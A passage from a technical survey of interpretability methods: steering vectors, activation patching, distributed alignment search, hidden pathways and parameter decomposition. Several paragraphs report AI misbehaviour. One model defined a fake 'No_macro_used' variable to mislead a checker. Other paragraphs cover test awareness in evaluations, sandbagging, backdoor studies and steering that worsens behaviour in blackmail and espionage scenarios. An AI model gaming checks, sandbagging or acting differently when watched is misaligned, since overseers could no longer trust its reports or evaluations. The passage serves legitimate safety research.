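Different vectors can have the same effect on the output, so the effect alone does not determine which vector was added. In the earlier example, activations have two numbers and the output score is *h*₁ − *h*₂. Adding *v* = (2, 1) raises the score by 2 − 1 = 1, and adding (0, −1) also raises it by 0 − (−1) = 1, although the two vectors are more than a right angle apart (their cosine similarity is −1/√5, or about −0.45). They differ by (2, 2), which changes both numbers equally and so does not change the score. Adding any multiple of (1, 1) to *v* therefore gives a vector with the same effect.

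Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to steering at a single layer. When the strength α is small, the change in the logits is approximately

α*Jv*

where *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some vector *v*₀, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. All such vectors *v*₀ together form the null space of *J*.

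The stated assumptions are mild. The later layers must have gradients almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough for the trait to show in the activations, and steering must be able to affect the output. But the proof also depends on *J* having a null space, which is not guaranteed, because *J* has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension of the activation, and so usually has far more rows than columns. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

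Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large in practice. They found that activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the proof concerns directions that the later layers ignore, and they acknowledge that they have not shown these to be the same as the directions along which activations vary little. They used 200 prompts, so if each prompt supplied one activation, the count could not have been above 200 in any model.

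They then steered both models on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random vector at right angles to *v* made little difference, as measured by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible, and the average over ten random vectors was between 0.06 and 0.19 for each trait and model. They also compared *v* with the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* stayed below 0.27.

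These results are weaker than they look. A vector made by adding something to *v* still contains all of *v*, so its success does not show that *v* is the wrong direction. Similar scores for two different vectors might also mean that neither had much effect. In another experiment, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

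In the Qwen model, adding a random vector as long as *v* moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with *v* had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing *v* with a random vector moved them further still. But replacing *v* is a bigger change, about √2 times as long, so in a model equally sensitive in every direction, adding a random vector would move the logits 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as far as replacing *v* with one. This ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. Llama's lower ratios suggest that it responds less to random directions than to *v*.

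Safety tests usually measure a single score, such as the rate of blackmail. If that score depends linearly on an activation with 4,096 numbers, its null space has 4,095 dimensions, so many different vectors will change it by the same amount. The experiments do not establish that many vectors have identical effects on a model's whole output. A single vector can also have several effects, as Hewitt's does when it steers towards a different task at each of four strengths.

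Non-identifiability limits what investigators can infer from a vector's effect on the output alone. But they also know how they built the vector, and they can measure its effects on other behaviours and how much of it is present in the activations when they do not steer.

### Narrowing the choice

Comparison vectors should match the named vector in strength, layers, token positions and the kind of contrast they come from, and differ only in meaning. A vector of random numbers is too weak a comparison because it will contain very little of any direction that affects the behaviour. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with a given direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Contrast vectors come from real activations. If those vary mainly along 100 directions, an unrelated contrast vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with any one of them. This may partly explain why a contrast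 vector made from a sentence about a bookshelf can affect whether a model attempts blackmail.

The test also needs enough comparison vectors. If the named vector is no different in kind from *n* comparison vectors, it still has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of having the largest effect. That chance is 25 percent with three comparison vectors and 5 percent with 19. An investigator who tries four named vectors and picks the best needs more than 19 comparison vectors to keep the chance at 5 percent.

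Comparing a direction with random ones can change a conclusion. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Steering along a direction from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions, but a direction built from the trigger itself worked better.

Experiments that remove directions also need a matched comparison. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with vectors for risk-taking. They suspected that the vectors changed the models' questionnaire answers partly through shortcuts, such as associations with particular words. Removing twelve shortcut directions from the activations largely abolished the effect on these answers, but removing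 twelve random directions left 99 percent of it. The researchers could therefore attribute the loss to the shortcut directions.

Investigators can also build several vectors for the same concept from unrelated material and compare their effects. In Opus 4.6, three of the four test-awareness vectors did little. The three vectors for Mythos Preview agreed better, but they are not fully independent, since their prompts all came from the same pipeline.

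A cosine of 0.78 between two such vectors may or may not mean that they represent the same thing. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends first finding the highest cosine that noise in the data allows. For example, if two vectors built from different halves of the same prompts have a cosine of 0.8, then 0.78 is about as close as any two vectors could come. The study compared vectors for hiding harmless instructions with vectors for hiding harmful ones. In two Qwen models the cosine between them was at this limit, so they were effectively one direction. In MiniMax-M2.5 it was slightly below the limit, so the vectors were very similar but distinguishable.

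Two vectors can also agree closely because they share a confound. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering Qwen3.6-27B towards the automated grader made it behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in the blackmail scenario. In the comments, one reader suggested that the model associates the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so steering away from it weakens both. Another reader took the direction for the type of evaluator and a direction for the grading criterion, removed the part they shared, and steered with what was left of each. This should reveal whether two vectors agree only because of a shared part.

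Vectors with the same effect on one behaviour may have different effects on another. Suppose the model in the two-number example has a second output score, *h*₁ + *h*₂. Adding *v* raises this score by 3, but adding (0, −1) lowers it by 1. If the meaning of *v* implies that the second score should rise, measuring that score rules out (0, −1).

The sycophancy result for Opus 4.6 tests another explanation for the model's increased cooperation with misuse. Subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" pushes the model towards ordinary conversation, which might make it more obliging in general. If so, it should also become more sycophantic, but sycophancy stayed near zero.

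Hua and colleagues tested steering in a case where they knew the correct result in advance. They trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering against test awareness made the model act during evaluations as it did in deployment. Type hints are harmless, so a vector that merely weakened the model's caution would probably not have had this effect. But they deliberately trained this habit into the model, and test awareness that arises in ordinary training may work differently.

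Predictions across models have been less successful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open models towards and away from test awareness, and found that even the direction of the change in behaviour depended on the model and the task. One reason may be that there is more than one kind of test awareness. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes treated a request as a test of its abilities and sometimes as a test of its limits. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated the request as a test of its abilities. Suppressing both kinds of awareness could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was present.

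If a concept governs ordinary behaviour, its activation should also vary with that behaviour without steering. In the two-number example, the average activation is (3, 1) on prompts that show the behaviour and (1, 0) on control prompts. The first average contains 1.4 of *v* and the second contains 0.4. Along (0, −1), the averages are −1 and 0, so there is less of this vector when the behaviour occurs. Steering with either vector raises the score, but only *v* also increases when the behaviour occurs naturally. The size of that natural increase also indicates how much steering is reasonable before it produces internal states that ordinary inputs do not.

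Anthropic looked for natural test awareness in the audits of Mythos Preview by generating written descriptions of the model's activations just before each response. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, it found awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, mostly without mention in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. In transcripts of internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. The descriptions therefore separate audits from real use, although the coding work rarely involved stakes as high as those in the audits.

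Alignment scores were not obviously different in the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness of being tested. If this awareness were holding back bad behaviour, one might expect better scores there. But scenarios differ in many other ways, so comparing repeated runs of the same scenario would be fairer. The measurements of awareness are also uncertain, because a probe for it agreed only weakly with the written descriptions.

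An intervention is also needed to show that a naturally occurring activation affects the model's output. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros despite an instruction not to, then defined an unused variable called No_macro_used and set it to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a checker, but Anthropic did not test whether that representation influenced what the model wrote.

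*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examined whether a test-awareness direction causes deliberate underperformance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direction distinguished prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as deployment with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but, as the title indicates, this did not carry over to the underperformance. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition. A vector built from contrasting prompts can mix the two, so steering with it may change behaviour by changing how the model acts on recognition, even if changing recognition alone would have had no effect.

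## Checking that the intervention uses the model's own mechanism

Even when a direction tracks the right concept and patching along it changes the answer as predicted, the change may come through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Suppose activations on the hydrogen prompts differ along some direction depending on whether the prompt includes the user's opinion, and patching along that direction makes the model answer helium. This is evidence about how the model comes to agree with users only if the patched activation affects later layers in the same way as a natural one.

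### A dormant pathway

Suppose a component has two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the network's output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, where *h*₃ is a unit outside the component. The unit *h*₂ is 0 on every input, so the component contributes nothing and the behaviour depends on *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ is −1 or 1 depending on the input and always equals *h*₃, but no later part of the network uses it.

The investigator now patches a single direction within the component, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. If *s* is the component's activation in the source run and *t* is its activation in the run that receives the patch, the new activation is

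*t* + (*v* · *s* − *v* · *t*)*v*

This replaces the amount of *v* in *t* and leaves the rest of *t* unchanged. With *s* = (1, 0) and *t* = (−1, 0), the amounts of *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is the output of the source run.

Patching *h*₁ alone, *h*₂ alone or both units together leaves the output at −1. The patch along *v* changes the output because *h*₁ differs between the inputs and *h*₂ can affect the output, although neither unit does both. The effect of this patch is therefore misleading evidence that the component carries the signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a similar toy network to argue that patching part of an activation can mislead. They call the direction of *h*₁ causally disconnected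 and that of *h*₂ dormant.

Many such combinations are possible in transformers. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect anything later in the model.

### Learning which part to patch

Investigators rarely know the right direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one by gradient descent. For the hydrogen question it could go as follows:

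1. Write down a simple algorithm that might describe the model, such as "find the option the user endorses, then give that option". The endorsed option is the algorithm's intermediate variable.
2. Choose a source prompt and a target prompt in which this variable differs. Use the algorithm to work out the answer to the target prompt if the variable had its value from the source prompt.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix *R*, copy the first *k* numbers from the source to the target, rotate back and run the rest of the model.
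4. Adjust *R* to make the algorithm's answer more likely, without changing the model's weights.
5. Test the result on new pairs of prompts. The share on which the model gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

When *k* is 1, this is the patch from the toy example with a learned *v*. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

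Training optimises *R* only for producing the right answer, so *R* can end up using a dormant pathway as easily as the natural mechanism. Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task about Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and used DAS to find directions that made the model choose the wrong name.

They searched for a direction in two places in layer 8: the residual stream as it leaves the layer, and the neurons of the layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Layer 8 lies between the heads that signal which name is repeated and the name mover heads that use this signal. They then removed from each direction the part that later components could not use. For the MLP, this was the part that its output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, the part that the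 main name movers do not use. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100 percent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

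Removing the unused part preserves most of the residual stream direction's effect but eliminates most of the MLP direction's. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP direction also works on sentences with new names and wording, so overfitting to the training sentences does not explain its effect.

### How common dormant pathways are

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so its neurons' activations will differ with the signal, including in dimensions that its output matrix ignores. Some other pattern of neuron activations will produce an output that the later component responds to. Adding this pattern to one of the ignored dimensions that vary with the signal gives a misleading direction, whatever the MLP learned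 in training. When they replaced the MLP's weights in GPT-2 with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

They acknowledge that the MLP may really represent the order of the names twice, in ways that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because the cancellation would have to be near-perfect and the same would have to be true of almost every MLP along the route.

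In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that these directions are common but deny that they are illusions. Natural activations vary in many dimensions that the next weights map to zero, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a real representation should avoid those dimensions. To show that the test can reject a good direction, they treat all three units of the toy network as one component and test *h*₃, which carries the signal. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector has only 20 percent of the original effect.

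The 20 percent figure applies only if the vector is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores its full effect. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which keeps 40 percent without rescaling, more than *h*₃ does. So if all three units belong to one component, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction in their toy example is artificial. For real models, they rely on treating attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream as separate parts, which they justify by the different jobs that heads and MLPs do.

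Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a null result. A logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logits by half is still important.

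In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed a larger GPT-2 model's answers, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others. These results show that a search can find a misleading direction, but they give little evidence of how often a well-designed search would.

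### When the search is too flexible

DAS is meant to show that a simple algorithm describes a network, in the sense that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. This relation is called causal abstraction. The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that separates an activation into parts that correspond to the algorithm's variables. A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Some concepts do not, which is a reason to use a more flexible map.

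*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

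If each activation comes from only one input, a flexible enough map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and pick an activation that makes the network give the same answer. A perfect match between the algorithm and the network may therefore show what the map can compute, even if the network computes its answer in some other way.

Sutter and colleagues also matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even in models with random weights. With a linear map, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability and came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

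A flexible map can also hide where a network represents a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. One of the algorithms tested on the small network stayed at about 50 percent accuracy even with the flexible map, probably because the map was too small. Still, an accuracy figure means little unless the investigator also reports how flexible the map was and how accurate it is on an untrained network. A linear map reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, since the misleading patch along (1, 1)/√2 was also linear.

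### Activations the model never produces

The misleading patch produced (0, 1), but ordinary inputs produce only (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the toy component. Researchers call an activation off-distribution when ordinary inputs would not produce it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often produce such activations.

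One reason is that combining numbers from two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius *r* around zero. Combining the first number of (*r*, 0) with the second number of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it is √2 times *r* from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that patching individual numbers can move activations outside any convex region except a box aligned with the axes.

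In tests on language models, adding a difference in means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and using Boundless DAS each produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from one another. This applies even to methods that change behaviour as intended.

The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, setting *h*₁ to 5 in the toy component is unnatural but doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning any part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the answer after the intervention.

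A difference in means can do this. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The inputs are four numbers long:

| Class | Natural activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

One of the three units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and is active only if the result is positive. It is inactive for all four natural activations. The difference in means between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which this unit's value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now classifies the activation as A, but only because of a unit that no natural member of class A activates. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 1, 1) also leads to class A, but through a unit that some natural members do activate, so the two cases can't be told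 apart from the classifications alone.

Whether an unnatural activation is a problem also depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that a vector is enough to change the model's behaviour, how it does so may not matter. It does matter if an investigator claims that the model uses the vector when no one intervenes.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the DAS training objective that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. But the term penalises harmless and pernicious differences alike, and a small difference can still activate a hidden pathway. They did not resolve how to tell harmless differences from pernicious ones.

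### Planting pathways to test the tests

Tests for hidden pathways are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which successful interventions in an ordinary model depend on such a pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

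The main tasks were making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and choosing a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Each planted unit in a later layer computes

*a* = ReLU(*u* · *x* − *b*)

Here *x* is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of *u* · *x* on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 5, *b* might be 5.2. The unit is then inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that raises *u* · *x* to 6 makes *a* equal to 0.8.

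Some pathways used new units to change the output directly. Others sent the extra signal through one existing neuron or spread it over 64. In the hardest case, called in-range, the pathway spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each neuron's value within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

To test whether an intervention depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switch those units off. If the intervention had produced the expected answer but the answer changes back without the units, they call the intervention a wrong-mechanism success. The interventions they tested included full patches, difference-in-means interventions at various strengths, and several kinds of distributed alignment search (DAS).

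Liu and Chen found that DAS often used the planted pathway. When they trained it on models with any of the three more visible kinds of pathway, planted units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task. On verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7 percent of successes in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

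Training the directions on an unmodified model did not fully prevent this. When Liu and Chen applied these directions to models with visible pathways, at up to four times the normal strength, the planted units still dominated 31 to 77 percent of the successes on the pronoun task. A direction that uses the natural mechanism at ordinary strengths can therefore activate a hidden pathway when an investigator applies it too strongly.

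### Why distance is not enough

In the toy component, a limit on how far an altered activation can be from natural ones cannot reject the misleading activation without also rejecting the harmless one. The misleading activation (0, 1) is √2, or about 1.4, from the nearest natural activation, and the harmless activation (5, 0) is 4 away.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patches that are far from natural activations, then classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This test would classify (5, 0) as harmless, but it could also classify a patch as pernicious when it only pushes a natural direction a long way. It would not flag a patch that uses a hidden pathway close to the natural activations.

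Liu and Chen compared such measures using only successful interventions, because those are the ones researchers interpret. Each score below is the chance that a measure ranks a success that used the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than one that used the model's own mechanism, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
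|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the unnatural part on other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The measure in the third row, from Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of an activation to natural prompts and records the largest change in the output.

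On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism usually produced activations closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the measure would not solve the problem, because on verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B the nearest-activation distance was slightly better than chance without reversal.

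### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, using natural prompts that lead to the same answer and leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent of values at each end. It then repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the decision is lost:

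HPC = max(0, sign(*D*) × (*D* − *D*′)) / *m*

Here *D* is the logit difference after the intervention, *D*′ is the same difference with the neurons clamped, and *m* is the median size of the difference on natural prompts. If *D* is 4, *D*′ is 1 and *m* is 3, HPC is 1, which means that clamping reduced the difference by as much as its median size on natural prompts. Changes that have no effect on the later layers give a score of 0.

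Clamping works well for visible pathways, but Liu and Chen designed these pathways to push individual neurons out of range, which is what the test detects. They treat these scores as a sanity check. The scores also vary with how the analysis is run. Pooling the interventions from all configurations lowered them to between 0.68 and 0.77 on GPT-2's pronoun task, and repeating one configuration on a different processor changed its score from 0.86 to 0.76.

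In-range pathways are harder to detect, and no existing test does so reliably. Clamping individual neurons scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. This method can miss unusual combinations of normal values. For example, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each within the normal range for adults, but very few people have both. The local projection therefore moves each layer's activations towards combinations found in similar natural runs before clamping them. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, the score reached only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

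### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models and measured the share of successful interventions that had an HPC above 1. For full patches, differences in means and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8 percent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen also tried a restricted form of DAS, which cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS finds or the main axes of variation in the activations. If these excluded directions contain the whole natural signal, any success must come from something else. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main axis excluded, the restricted search succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen think the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that success in an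 unexpected place can reflect a real, distributed representation.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 with one axis excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded, about 30 percent in each case. On the pronoun task, the shares were 14 and 12 percent. All these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, which pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. These successes may rely on the wrong mechanism, but Qwen has no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm this. Self-repair could also distort the score, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

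The low rates elsewhere do not rule out hidden pathways either. In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 identified 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of successes through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier position.

### What to check in practice

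Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream where possible, since all information at a token position passes through it. An investigator who has to search inside an MLP should also patch the whole MLP, and should repeat the patch along the chosen direction without the part that the output matrix ignores. If removing that part greatly reduces the effect, the result needs further investigation, but the reduction does not establish which explanation is right.

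Another useful check is to find which components write to the direction and which use it. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the heads that signal the repeated name write to the residual stream direction they studied. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This is evidence that the model uses the direction even without an intervention, which a changed answer cannot show.

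For the hydrogen question, a clamping test would keep each neuron within the range it takes on ordinary prompts that the model answers with helium. If patching out the user's opinion restores the helium answer only when some neurons leave those ranges, the patch is poor evidence about the natural mechanism. If the model still answers helium with the neurons clamped, the investigator has ruled out only the pathways that the test can detect.

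Changing how DAS is trained can also help. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers and tested it on GPT-2's pronoun task. When the pathways were visible, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when they barred DAS from the natural signal, at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted units.

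Even a developer who only wants to control the model should test the intervention in varied contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their example by giving the network a separate context signal. The altered activation led to class A when the signal was below 0.75, but to a third class, C, when it was above that. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 would have led to class C. Similarly, a steering vector could work on every test prompt and still cause an unrelated error in a context the tests did not include.

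## Decomposing the parameters into working parts

A patch along a direction in the model's activations can pass every available test without explaining how the weights compute that direction. Parameter decomposition studies the weights directly, by splitting them into parts small enough to examine one at a time and estimating which parts the model needs for each input.

### The limits of activations

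Activations depend on the text as well as on the weights, so a pattern in them may come from the data rather than from any computation. Suppose a weight matrix copies its input unchanged. If the inputs cluster by topic, so do the outputs, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the outputs could find a latent for each topic, although the matrix treats every topic alike. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) mentions a related concern, that methods based on activations may miss some of the causally relevant structure in the weights.

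An SAE also describes the activations at one point in the model without showing how the model gets from there to the next point. Transcoders address this by estimating an MLP's output from its input, using only a few latents at a time. They have the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

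Both SAEs and transcoders are prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every training example, which would reproduce the activations perfectly without capturing any general pattern. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared a per-layer transcoder of about 4,000 latents with one of about 32,000, counting two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their output vectors was above 0.5. Of the latents in use in the smaller transcoder, 57 percent had more than one match in the larger one.

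Bushnaq and colleagues also object that a transcoder is a substitute for the MLP. It usually has many more units, often of a different kind, so it can compute its output in ways the MLP could not. This makes it hard to turn a finding about a latent into an edit to the model's weights, or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

### What counts as a part

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple matrices:

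*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It reads how much of the direction *v* is in the input and writes that multiple of *u* to the output. A good decomposition meets four conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Removing the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the output.
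- Each part is as simple as possible.

For example, the matrix *W* = diag(2, 3) doubles the first number of its input and triples the second. It is the sum of two rank-one parts, (2, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) and (0, 3)ᵀ(0, 1). On the input (1, 0), the first part outputs (2, 0) and the second outputs (0, 0). Multiplying the second part by any number from 0 to 1 leaves the total output at (2, 0), so the second part is removable on this input. On (0, 1) the first part is removable, and on (1, 1) neither part is.

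Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine which parts to choose. The same matrix is also the sum of ½(2, 3)ᵀ(1, 1) and ½(2, −3)ᵀ(1, −1). This split needs both parts for the input (1, 0) or (0, 1), but only one for (1, 1) or (1, −1). The better split therefore depends on the inputs the model usually receives. Parameter decomposition still depends on the data, but the parts must add up to the model's actual weights.

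The third condition rules out many false decompositions. Suppose someone adds a special part for the input (1, 1), equal to ½(2, 3)ᵀ(1, 1), and a correction of the opposite sign that keeps the total equal to *W*. The special part alone gives the right output, (2, 3), so the new decomposition seems to use one part where the original used two. But switching the first two parts back on gives (4, 6), twice the right output. Without this condition, a decomposition could give every training example its own part and become a lookup table.

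The condition also counts parts as needed when their effects cancel. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

### From attributions to adversarial masks

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each component was a vector as large as the model's entire set of weights. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, then ran the model with only the *k* highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fault the method for the memory its full-size components need, its sensitivity to the choice of *k*, and its reliance on gradients, which are often poor estimates of causal importance.

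Their stochastic method, published in June 2025, splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. Small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training rewards outputs that match the original model's and penalises high values of *g*, so only subcomponents that the model cannot do without should get a high importance. The method recovered the known mechanisms in a series of toy models, including two that had been too hard for the attribution-based version.

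*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) describes an alternative from the same period called local loss landscape decomposition. This method also looks for directions in the weights that only some inputs use, but it reconstructs the gradients for each example instead of the weights.

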